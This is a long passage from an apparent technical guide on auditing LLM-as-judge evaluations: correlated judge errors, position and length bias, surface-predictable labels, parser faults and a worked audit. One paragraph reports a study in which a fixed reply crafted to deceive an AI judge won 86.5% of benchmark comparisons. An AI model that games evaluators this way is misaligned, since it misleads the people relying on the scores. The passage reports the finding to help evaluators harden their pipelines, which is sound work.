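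Here "wrong" means different from the voters' order. Flash-Lite and Haiku fit the hopeful argument, since their rankings were close to the human one despite their low kappas. Those kappas were low partly because Han and Kim had excluded tied votes, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Luna's ranking was close to random, since shuffling the nine systems would misorder 18 of the 36 pairs on average. Without Luna, the median tau rises from 0.67 to 0.78, which is still below the prediction.

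Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. Tau is also a coarse measure when there are only nine systems to rank. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and agreement but randomly placed errors, and every real judge's tau fell within the range those simulations produced. The taus alone therefore can't show whether a judge's errors favor particular systems, though the provider preferences found in the same data show that some judges' errors do.

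Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliably match human preferences. Human votes showed a clear preference in 23 system pairs. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reliably identified the preferred system in 22 of them with only 25 verdicts per pair, fewer than the number of human votes needed on some pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to identify it reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

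### When a second judge confirms the result

A team without human votes can repeat the comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result only if both agree. Han and Kim measured how much this helps on the same 23 pairs, using the three cheaper judges and counting a conclusion only when a judge's preference was statistically significant.

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached | Conclusions that matched the voters |
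|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring a second judge to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't help, because both were wrong about the same pair.

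Whether a second opinion helped depended on which judge the team started with. A team that started with Luna would have gone from 50% correct to 88%, while one that started with Haiku would have lost 15 of its 23 conclusions and been no more accurate on the rest. Without human votes, neither team could tell whether the second opinion had improved its accuracy. The figures for Luna rest on only eight shared conclusions. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results, for what they call a logistical reason.

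### One vote per comparison

The three cheaper judges often disagreed with the voter on the same comparisons. When all three picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

Han and Kim caution that each comparison has only one vote, from one user. Noise in the votes can therefore look like a bias common to the judges. If three judges were always right and 15% of users clicked on the worse answer, all three judges would contradict the voter on 15% of comparisons, while multiplying their separate rates of disagreement would predict 0.3%. In the real data, many votes average out for each of the 23 system pairs, and the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one pair. This suggests that voter noise explains a good part of the 15.8%.

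The same caution applies to a result Han and Kim report from Arena. The twelve judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter, and even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Leaving ties aside, this could happen if users split about 61 to 39 on every comparison and the judges always picked the more popular answer. It could also happen if users were unanimous on every comparison and the judges were all wrong on 39% of them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and finding it would take several votes on each comparison. In either case, twelve matching verdicts don't reliably predict what the next user will prefer.

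### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided the single-vote problem by using items that 100 people had labelled. The study measures how much independent information a panel contains. Suppose each judge's error has variance *v* and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The sum of *k* errors has variance *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)φ*v*, so their average has variance

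*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

An average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Three judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same error correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or two votes.

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three data sets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The most common human label counted as correct.

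| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Accuracy expected if judges were independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | about 94% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | about 92% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | about 96% | 91.2% |

Items that are hard for everyone will cause some shared errors, so Kohli grouped the items by how much the human labellers disagreed and estimated the expected accuracy within each group. On MNLI, this measure of difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Weighting the better judges more heavily didn't help much. On the pairwise comparisons in RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

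Unanimous verdicts were still more likely to be right. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, compared with 72% for the panel overall. But independent judges of the same quality would have been right on more than 99.9% of unanimous items, so a team that assumes its judges are independent will badly underestimate the risk that a unanimous verdict is wrong.

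Comparing a panel with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because a team needs correct labels to know which judge is best. Kohli's error rates imply that the average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. A panel offers some protection against picking a bad judge, as the second judge did in Han and Kim's study.

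### Why different judges make the same mistakes

We can write judge *j*'s bias towards a candidate as *c* + *u_j*, where *c* is common to all the judges and *u_j* is specific to judge *j*. Averaging over many judges shrinks the contribution of *u_j* towards zero but leaves *c* unchanged, just as averaging over reruns of a single judge leaves that judge's bias unchanged.

Several things can contribute to *c*. Judges from different companies were trained on much of the same text, and many of them give higher scores for the same features in an answer. In Kohli's data, 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of items. Judges in a panel also usually receive the same stored answers and the same prompt, so if a length limit cut off X's answers, every judge grades the incomplete versions.

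Judges of very different kinds can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The judges scored essays, dialogues and other outputs against the criteria of a rubric. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

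Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using Jev first and sending its uncertain verdicts to an ordinary judge from the same price tier. Even when they used the correct labels to choose the cut-off for uncertainty, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. On criteria with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and they mostly gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels, or rating habits not written into the rubric, could cause this. Rounding may also contribute. On a set of essays by English learners, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. This raised the average label by almost a quarter of a level, which makes every judge look stricter.

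### Fifteen expected results

Ayyagari used the ten-run study to check 15 results that one might expect, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating Opus 4.1. Most of these expectations came from vendors' rankings of their own models or from public leaderboards. Twelve of the 15 results held in all ten runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

Of the four results that the other judges overturned, three failed because judges consistently named different winners. The fourth failed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in one run out of ten. If a result only has to hold in most of each judge's runs, 10 of the 15 held for every judge. These are expectations, not gold labels, so a failure doesn't show that a judge was wrong.

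On Arena-Hard, entire rankings also changed more from judge to judge than from run to run. The average tau between two runs of Gemini was 0.96. Gemini's tau was 0.87 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 with Sonnet 4.5 and 0.42 with Sonnet 4.6. At 0.42, about 13 of 45 model pairs changed order. The cut-off answers may explain part of the disagreement. On AlpacaEval, which Sonnet 4.6 did not complete, Gemini's tau was again 0.87 with Haiku but rose to 0.96 with Sonnet 4.5.

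Two of the 15 expectations failed because all the judges agreed against them. On AlpacaEval, three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter on average. When Ayyagari kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the reference answer, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus, so the three judges' agreement may have come from a shared preference for longer answers. In the other case, the judges preferred a smaller Qwen model to a larger one even after both of Ayyagari's length adjustments, so the expectation itself may be wrong.

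### Labels that a surface rule can predict

A judge can match human labels for the wrong reasons, even though those labels come from outside the family of language models. Chen and colleagues, whose two conditions for a valid judge appeared earlier, trained simple predictors on five public label sets, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of letters. Four of the sets consist of paired answers, where random guessing is right half the time.

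| Label set | Where the labels come from | Labels the surface predictor reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

MT-Bench's experts agreed with one another about 81% of the time when both picked a winner. A judge that matched 70% of their votes would seem to have covered most of the distance from chance, at 50%, to human agreement, but it would barely beat a program that uses surface features and doesn't understand the answers. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between human agreement and the best surface predictor, because only agreement above the predictor's is evidence that the judge assesses quality.

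RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a surface cue can fail. It limited the length of the chosen answers so that a judge couldn't succeed by favouring long ones, but this reversed the length cue and left it about as useful as before. In the released data, the chosen answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Two judges might each recognise the better answer on 80% of pairs and decide the rest by length, one choosing the shorter answer and the other the longer. If the shorter answer is also the better one in 59.7% of those harder pairs, as in the benchmark overall, the first judge scores 80% + 0.597 × 20%, or 91.9%, and the second scores 88.1%. The first ranks higher although both are equally good at recognising quality, and a team that chose it for its score would bring a preference for short answers into its next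 evaluation.

The surface predictors learned from labels in the same set, an advantage that a judge normally lacks. When Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on one set and tested it on another, its kappa dropped to 0.16 and 0.11 in the only two combinations where this was possible. The 55% to 67% figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how much a typical judge gains from surface cues.

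The leak is real whether answers are tested one at a time or in pairs, and the large difference between the two results comes mostly from a change of scale. Chen and colleagues argue that checking answers one at a time hides most of the problem, since their predictors scored only 0.07 to 0.30 in that test. Those scores are corrected for chance, but the percentages for pairs are not. With the same correction, the predictors score 0.10 to 0.35 on pairs, and for RewardBench and RM-Bench they score lower on pairs than on single answers.

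One set was far worse than these four. Its labels depended entirely on how the text had been produced, and a predictor using only surface features was right on 99.6% of pairs. Even if every label in such a set is correct, agreement with it can't distinguish a judge that assesses quality from one that measures only surface features. RM-Bench came closest to removing these cues. It presents each pair of answers in three styles, so that no single style marks the better one.

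### When human preference is the target

A predictable label can still be a good one. Longer and better-formatted answers are sometimes more useful, and people may like them. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether MT-Bench's voters were responding to length itself or to something that comes with it.

If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its users will prefer, the users' votes are the right standard. Any preference they have for longer or formatted answers is part of what the company wants to measure, so a judge that ignored it would be less valid for this purpose. Arena trained a scoring model on millions of votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

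The same votes are a weaker standard for accuracy or safety, because voters can't always check what they read. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference. Among the five judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched voters less well than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though they can't test this with their data. If that is the reason, a team that picked its judge by agreement with voters would choose Haiku and get a worse judge of facts.

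## Which tests expose a false winner?

Repeating the evaluation with one thing changed can show whether the winner is an artefact of the setup. The winner should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the two answers, but adding a factual error to one answer, or making another change that matters, should shift the verdict accordingly. An exact rerun can't test either expectation because it changes nothing.

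Some verdicts will change by chance in any new run, so a team needs a way to recognise a real shift. It can compare the two runs prompt by prompt and count the outcomes that moved towards X (*u*) and towards Y (*v*). Pure noise should move about as many in each direction, in which case

*z* = (*u* − *v*) / √(*u* + *v*)

will usually fall between −2 and 2. For the 56 and 49 outcomes that moved between two of Yorke's unchanged runs, *z* was 0.7. If a change moved 25 outcomes towards X and 70 towards Y, *z* would be −4.6, far more than noise would normally produce.

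### Reading the outputs

The easiest test needs no new model calls. The team checks a random sample of recorded verdicts against the judge's text. It also counts wins, ties, unreadable outputs and cut-off answers separately for each candidate and each question.

Implausible totals are the clearest sign of a fault. Examples include a small model scoring 100%, a label never appearing in hundreds of verdicts, or wins, losses and ties not adding up to the number of prompts. The parser that read "incorrect" as "correct" caused the first two. If a parser misreads 10% of verdicts, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of containing at least one misread verdict. If a fault affects only 1% of verdicts, the chance falls to 26%, so it is also important to check the totals for the full set.

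Counting missing verdicts by question can reveal clusters that an overall rate hides. In Zhu's science-answer test, 30 outputs (14%) lacked a full set of verdicts. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, and for two of those questions, no answer had a full set.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, decided in advance to exclude any judge with more than 1% unreadable outputs. Devstral Small 2 failed because it wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in code formatting, which the parser didn't accept. They also excluded gpt-oss-20b, which had 33 unreadable outputs, although it had picked the better answer 98% of the time under one prompt.

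It also helps to read the judge's explanations. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that verdicts can be stable even when the reasoning behind them is fragile, and recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check. But reading the explanations won't reveal most biases. A judge that picks an answer because it came first can still write a plausible explanation.

### Judging identical or equal answers

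A judge given two identical answers should declare a tie. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict *dark current*, after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They tested two judges on 102 items from RewardBench 2, using a neutral prompt and one that set a higher bar for naming a winner. Neither judge picked a winner between identical answers under either prompt.

With no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Zero failures in 102 pairs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.9%.

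A judge can pass a test with identical answers and still have a severe position bias, because identical text is easier to recognise than equal quality. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers. On 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it picked the same position in both orders 58 times. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, though, identical answers can test position bias, because an unbiased judge should pick the first copy about half the time.

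The test also doesn't measure whether a judge calls too many ties. Usami and colleagues checked this by pairing the same good answers with answers that the benchmark labels as worse. They later repeated the test with two other judges. The table shows the results out of 204 comparisons under the neutral and strict prompts.

| Judge | Picked the better answer (neutral → strict) | Called a tie | Picked the worse answer |
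|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 168 → 120 | 1 → 67 | 35 → 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 178 → 162 | 3 → 14 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | 185 → 183 | 1 → 2 | 18 → 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 182 → 177 | 12 → 15 | 10 → 12 |

The strict prompt removed 48 of Qwen2.5-32B's correct verdicts and only 19 of its wrong ones. In the earlier experiment, the researchers also gave it pairs in which one answer met exactly one more requirement than the other. With the strict prompt, its rate of picking the better answer fell from 94% to 50%, and it called the missed pairs ties. The same prompt eliminated its false preferences between equal answers, so a team that tested only equal answers would have seen only an improvement.

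The meaning of a tie depends on the pair of answers being compared. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts a tie as a success when the two answers have the same content, and as lost information when one is moderately better.

Equally good answers are hard to produce in prose because two wordings may differ in quality. Usami and colleagues instead used 96 small programming tasks. Each had a correct program, a differently written program that gave the same output for every allowed input, and a faulty program. Three judges called a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, whichever program came first. Two of them, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, also picked the correct program over the faulty one at least 95% of the time. Good results on these tasks may not carry over to others, because the tasks came from eight simple templates. On the ordinary benchmark answers, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner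 in 2 of 102 pairs of identical texts under the neutral prompt.

### Swapping order and labels

To separate the effects of position and label, which an ordinary swap changes together, a team can judge each pair four times. These made-up win rates for X show how:

| | X labelled A | X labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 62% | 56% |
| X shown second | 50% | 44% |

X gains 12 points from being first and 6 from being labeled A. An ordinary swap changes position and label together, so it would show the 18-point gap between 62% and 44% but not how much each contributes. Printing answer B before answer A is unusual and might affect the judge, so the test is worth repeating with labels that have no natural order.

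The pattern within each pair is also informative. When two answers are equally good, any winner is a false preference, and Usami and colleagues split the rate of such verdicts into three parts:

false preference rate = same answer wins twice + same position wins twice + ½ × winner in one order only

Each part is a share of pairs. The last is halved because only one of the two verdicts names a winner. They applied this to the 60 pairs that met the same requirements:

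| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in one order only | False preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 25.8% |

The first two judges have nearly the same rate but different problems. Almost all of Llama's preferences followed position, so averaging the two orders would mostly cancel them. Nearly half of Qwen2.5-14B's preferences followed the answer itself, so they would remain after averaging. Some of these preferences may be legitimate, because the researchers didn't independently confirm that the answers were equal in quality.

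Swapping the order of the two answers can't detect errors caused by anything that moves with the answer, such as its length, its formatting or a missing ending. When a team tests a judge on labelled pairs, it should also count how often the correct label is A. That count would have exposed the RewardBench loader that always put the right answer first.

### Scoring an empty or irrelevant answer

If a team replaces one candidate's answers with blanks or a fixed irrelevant sentence, that candidate's win rate should fall close to zero. A higher rate may mean that the script records failed comparisons as ties, or that the judge's verdicts depend little on the question.

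Failures on blank answers should be counted separately from failures on real text. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on every pair of identical real answers, but picked a winner on all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs containing only spaces. Combining the three groups gives a failure rate of 67%, which hides the fact that every failure involved blank answers. If the pipeline rejects blank answers before judging, this fault may never affect a result.

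In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Ordinary fixed replies, including some that praised their own quality, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. But a fixed reply designed to deceive the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The length correction, which was meant to remove one bias, made the false result worse by raising the win rate from 76.9%.

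The judge in that experiment was a GPT-4 model from 2023. Ayyagari's study shows that AlpacaEval 2 is still used with much newer judges, and the 86.5% figure may not hold for them. The more lasting lesson is that a pipeline can reject ordinary nonsense and still be open to manipulation, so a leaderboard that accepts outside submissions needs a separate security test.

A more demanding test for an ordinary comparison pairs X's answers with the wrong prompts. The answers keep their usual length, formatting and tone but no longer address the question. If they often beat Y's answers to the right prompts, the judge is rewarding style. A judge that passes this test may still miss small differences between relevant answers.

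### Equalising length and format

You can test for formatting bias by using a script to remove headings, bold text and bullet points from both candidates' answers, then having the judge compare them again. If the winner's lead shrinks by more than noise would explain, formatting probably produced part of it. That part may still be deserved if the evaluation was meant to measure readability.

The simplest way to control for length is to count only pairs of answers that are similar in length. Usami and colleagues, for example, required the answers in a pair to differ by no more than 20 words and 25%. This method leaves the answers intact but discards prompts, and the remaining prompts may suit one candidate better.

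Padding the shorter answer avoids that loss but can change its meaning. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but their generator added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". For 67% of the edits in a first batch of 46, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. Automatically rejecting such phrases lowered that share to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra descriptive detail was harmless.

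Limits on length can fail too. RewardBench's limit reversed the length cue instead of removing it. Answers with equal length and formatting can still differ in other ways, such as apologies, tone and the habits of a model family.

### Planting a known defect

A team can rule out a judge that calls everything a tie by damaging copies of good answers in a known way, such as adding a wrong number or removing a step, and checking that the judge prefers the originals. Soumik ran this test with cut-off answers in *Judging the Judges*.

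Chen and colleagues combine harmless and meaningful edits in one test, which measures their two conditions for a valid judge. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on item *x*, and *J*(*Tx*) its verdict after an edit *T*. Then

*S* = share of harmless edits for which *J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)

*R* = share of meaningful edits for which *J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)

*S* measures invariance and *R* measures sensitivity. If a judge always returns the same verdict, *J*(*Tx*) equals *J*(*x*) after every edit, so *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Neither judge assesses quality, but both get 0.5 when *S* and *R* are averaged, the same as a judge with 0.5 on each measure. Chen and colleagues therefore report the two numbers separately.

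Evaluators also have to compare *R* with 1 − *S*. A judge that changes its verdict at random after 30% of all edits has *S* = 0.7 and *R* = 0.3, even though it can't tell the two kinds of edit apart.

The researchers tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims were meaningful, making a claim broader or more certain. For example, one extended a claim that a method may work in one river basin to all basins, and others removed "may" or added "substantially". Harmless edits changed only formatting, tone or word order.

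The researchers used one model family to write the edits, a second to check them and others as judges, to avoid testing models against their own opinions. Three people then labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits that most annotators agreed had the intended effect. They applied a cut-off to each judge's grades of the sentences to decide when its verdict had changed, and chose cut-offs that kept *S* at 0.90 or above for every judge.

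| Judge | *S* | *R* | Agreement with its own grades on a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.97 |
| Average of all seven judges | 0.945 | 0.319 | – |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of harmless edits and 31.9% of meaningful ones. They could tell the two apart, but missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. Llama 4 Scout almost always repeated its grades but detected fewer than one in ten meaningful edits, while the judge with the least repeatable grades detected the most.

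The judges detected a strengthened quantifier, such as "some" changed to "all", 44.5% of the time, but detected the removal of a hedge, such as "may", only 21.0% of the time. A pipeline that relied on them could therefore favour a candidate that makes overconfident claims.

These figures depend on the cut-offs. A lower cut-off would catch more real changes but also flag more harmless ones. The edits were subtle, and the test didn't include the strongest current models as judges. *S* doesn't cover length, because the annotators disagreed too much about the two kinds of edit that added text.

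A team looking for a false winner should plant the same defects in both candidates' answers. If the judge detects 70% of the defects in Y's answers but only 40% of those in X's, it gives X an unfair advantage. The team should also plant several kinds of defect and report the results for each kind separately, because a judge's accuracy can vary widely between them. One of Usami and colleagues' judges, given the strict prompt, agreed with the labels in 80% of comparisons on 485 items from RewardBench 2, but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

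Even a strong general model needs this test. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, finds that a high Elo rating doesn't predict how well a model catches wrong outputs. The main weakness of planted defects is that they may be more obvious than natural errors, and a team can plant only the kinds it thinks of.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

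To check for parser errors, the team can run a second, independently written parser on the judge's stored outputs. Because no model runs again, any changed verdict comes from a difference between the parsers, and a person can check which one is right. This test won't recover a verdict that the judge never finished.

**Token limit.** The team counts how many of each candidate's answers hit the token limit, then regenerates those answers with a higher limit. It should also regenerate some complete answers as a control, because a new answer may be better or worse by chance.

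**Prompt.** The judge should pick the same winner under two or three prompt wordings that people agree are equivalent, apart from the variation an ordinary rerun produces. The team should check both equal and unequal pairs, because a prompt change can improve verdicts on one kind and worsen them on the other. In a test with 32 programming tasks, Usami and colleagues changed only whether the prompt displayed a reference program that the judge couldn't choose. Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties on equivalent programs fell from 100% to 86%, while its rate of picking a correct program over a faulty one rose from 92% to 98%.

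A ranking against one fixed baseline opponent should stay the same when the team switches to another opponent of middling strength. When only two candidates matter, the team can also compare them directly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test suite that checks whether a judge's preferences are stable within pairs and free of cycles across a full set of answers. It needs no human labels, but a judge that always prefers the longest answer would pass both checks.

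Regrading the same answers with a judge from an unrelated model family can reveal that the original judge favors one family's answers. Disagreement between the two judges is a reason to investigate, but agreement is only limited evidence that the verdict is right, because judges often share errors.

### Two published audit protocols

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before a team deploys a judge:

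1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without stored responses.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

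This protocol would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, which is stable but strongly affected by the order of the answers. It would miss most faults elsewhere in the pipeline, because it tests the judge on benchmark answers instead of the candidates' own. Cut-off answers, a badly chosen baseline and a preference for one candidate's formatting could all go undetected.

The limit in step 5 is also loose. A position bias of 0.09 would pass, but it would give the first of two equal candidates 59% of the wins if they always appeared in the same order. Step 2 can miss a judge that favours the first answer on some prompts and the second on others, so the share of changed verdicts belongs in the report too.

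The audit guidance Google published in October 2026 has three parts, according to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Teams first score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. They then measure how well the judge agrees with human experts, correcting for chance. Finally, they use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two models assess the same output.

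The second part can expose a lenient judge that accepts nearly everything. Giving each judge a single criterion may reveal when good formatting has raised an accuracy score. The guidance lists answer order and length among the known biases, but none of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, swaps the order of the answers or tests the effect of length. If X always came first, a position bias shared by two judges could lead both to the same verdict each time. Cut-off answers and a poorly chosen baseline could also go unnoticed, because every judge would work from the same material.

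### A worked audit

Suppose a company compares a new model, X, with its current model, Y, on 500 prompts. For each prompt, an AI judge reads X's answer first, then Y's, and must pick a winner. X wins 57% of the comparisons, and in five reruns its win rate stays between 56.4% and 57.6%. But customers in a small trial preferred Y, so the company investigates.

The company starts with the stored outputs. The parser read all 50 sampled verdicts correctly, but 60 of Y's answers stop at the token cap and none of X's do. Y loses nearly all of those 60 comparisons. The company then gives the judge two copies of the same answer on 100 prompts, and the judge picks the first copy 68 times. An unbiased judge would pick it about 50 times, with a standard error of 5.

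Next, it swaps the order. X's win rate falls to 48%, with 25 outcomes moving towards X and 70 towards Y, so noise is a very unlikely explanation. Averaging the two orders gives X 52.5%. The company also regenerates Y's 60 cut-off answers with a higher cap and tests every combination:

| | Original cap | Higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Both orders averaged | 52.5% | 47.5% |

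X stays ahead after either repair alone and falls behind only when both are made. A company that stopped after one test might have concluded that X's win was sound. Changing one thing at a time is the right way to find faults, but the final comparison has to include all the repairs together.

The other tests show no serious problem. Removing the formatting changes the win rate by less than one percentage point, the judge detects planted errors about equally often in both models' answers, and X's win rate is 47% with a judge from another model family.

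The audit removed the evidence for X's lead, but the company still can't say that Y is better. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so X's 47.5% win rate is compatible with a tie. If X's true win rate is 47.5%, the company would need roughly 3,100 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Which test for which fault

Each fault below can pass at least one check that looks reassuring.

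| Fault | Tests most likely to expose it | A check it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parser misreads verdicts | Reading outputs, running a second parser | Recounting with the same parser |
| Length cap cuts off one candidate's answers | Counting answers at the cap, raising the cap | Swapping the order |
| Judge favours a position or letter | Swapping order and labels separately | Identical answers, if the prompt allows ties |
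| Judge calls too many ties | Pairs with a small known difference | Identical answers |
| Judge favours length or formatting | Answers of similar length, plain text for both | Swapping the order |
| Judge pays little attention to the question | Answers paired with the wrong prompts | Identical answers |
| Judge misses real changes in quality | Planted defects (low *R*) | Harmless edits (high *S*) |
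| Prompt wording decides the winner | Equivalent prompts, compared with reruns | Rerunning one prompt |
| Choice of baseline decides the winner | Another baseline, direct comparison | A second judge with the same baseline |
| Judge favours its own model family | A judge from an unrelated family | Swapping the order |
| Correct answer is always A in a test of judges | Counting correct labels by position | High raw accuracy |

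## How far can a biased result be corrected?

A team that finds a setup artefact can remove its cause and judge the answers again, or keep the biased verdicts and adjust the final numbers. Removing the cause works when the team knows what went wrong, as with a low token cap. Adjustment can also deal with biases nobody has identified, but it needs gold labels. It moves the result towards those labels, including any effect that surface cues had on them.

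### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. This requires a rule for pairs on which the two verdicts differ. Han and Kim gave a system the win only if both verdicts named it, and counted any other result as a tie, worth half a win. This rule still decides many outcomes with recent judges, because the two orders gave different results in 10.6% of comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5 and 21.5% with GPT-6 Luna.

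Averaging the two verdicts gives the same win rate when they name opposite winners, because a win and a loss average to half a win. The two rules differ only when one verdict is a win and the other a tie, which averages to three quarters of a win. Discarding the split pairs changes more, because it also removes them from the total. Suppose two candidates each meet the same reference model on 100 prompts:

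| Candidate | Wins in both orders | Losses in both orders | Split | Win rate, split = half a win | Win rate, split discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | **75%** |
| Y | 55 | 25 | 20 | **65%** | 68.8% |

Discarding the other prompts puts X first based on only 40. Counting each of the others as half a win is the safer default because it keeps every prompt in the total.

On a single prompt, averaging the verdicts from both orders shrinks the better answer's advantage but can't reverse it, provided the judge's pull towards one position is equally strong in both orders. Over a whole set of prompts, averaging can reverse the result, because small advantages shrink more than large ones. For example, a judge with a pull of 2 in the earlier equation picks the first of two equal answers 88% of the time. If X is slightly better than Y on 85% of prompts (*d* = 0.5) and much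 worse on the rest (*d* = −4), X would win 53% of the comparisons without the pull, but averaging the two orders gives it only 48%. Rankings against a fixed baseline can change for the same reason.

### Nine strategies on five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. These included using a plain baseline prompt, swapping the order of the answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning, scoring against a rubric, taking a majority vote, and combining reasoning, a rubric and a swap. The table shows how often each judge matched the labels on 400 human-labelled MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

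| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: baseline | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
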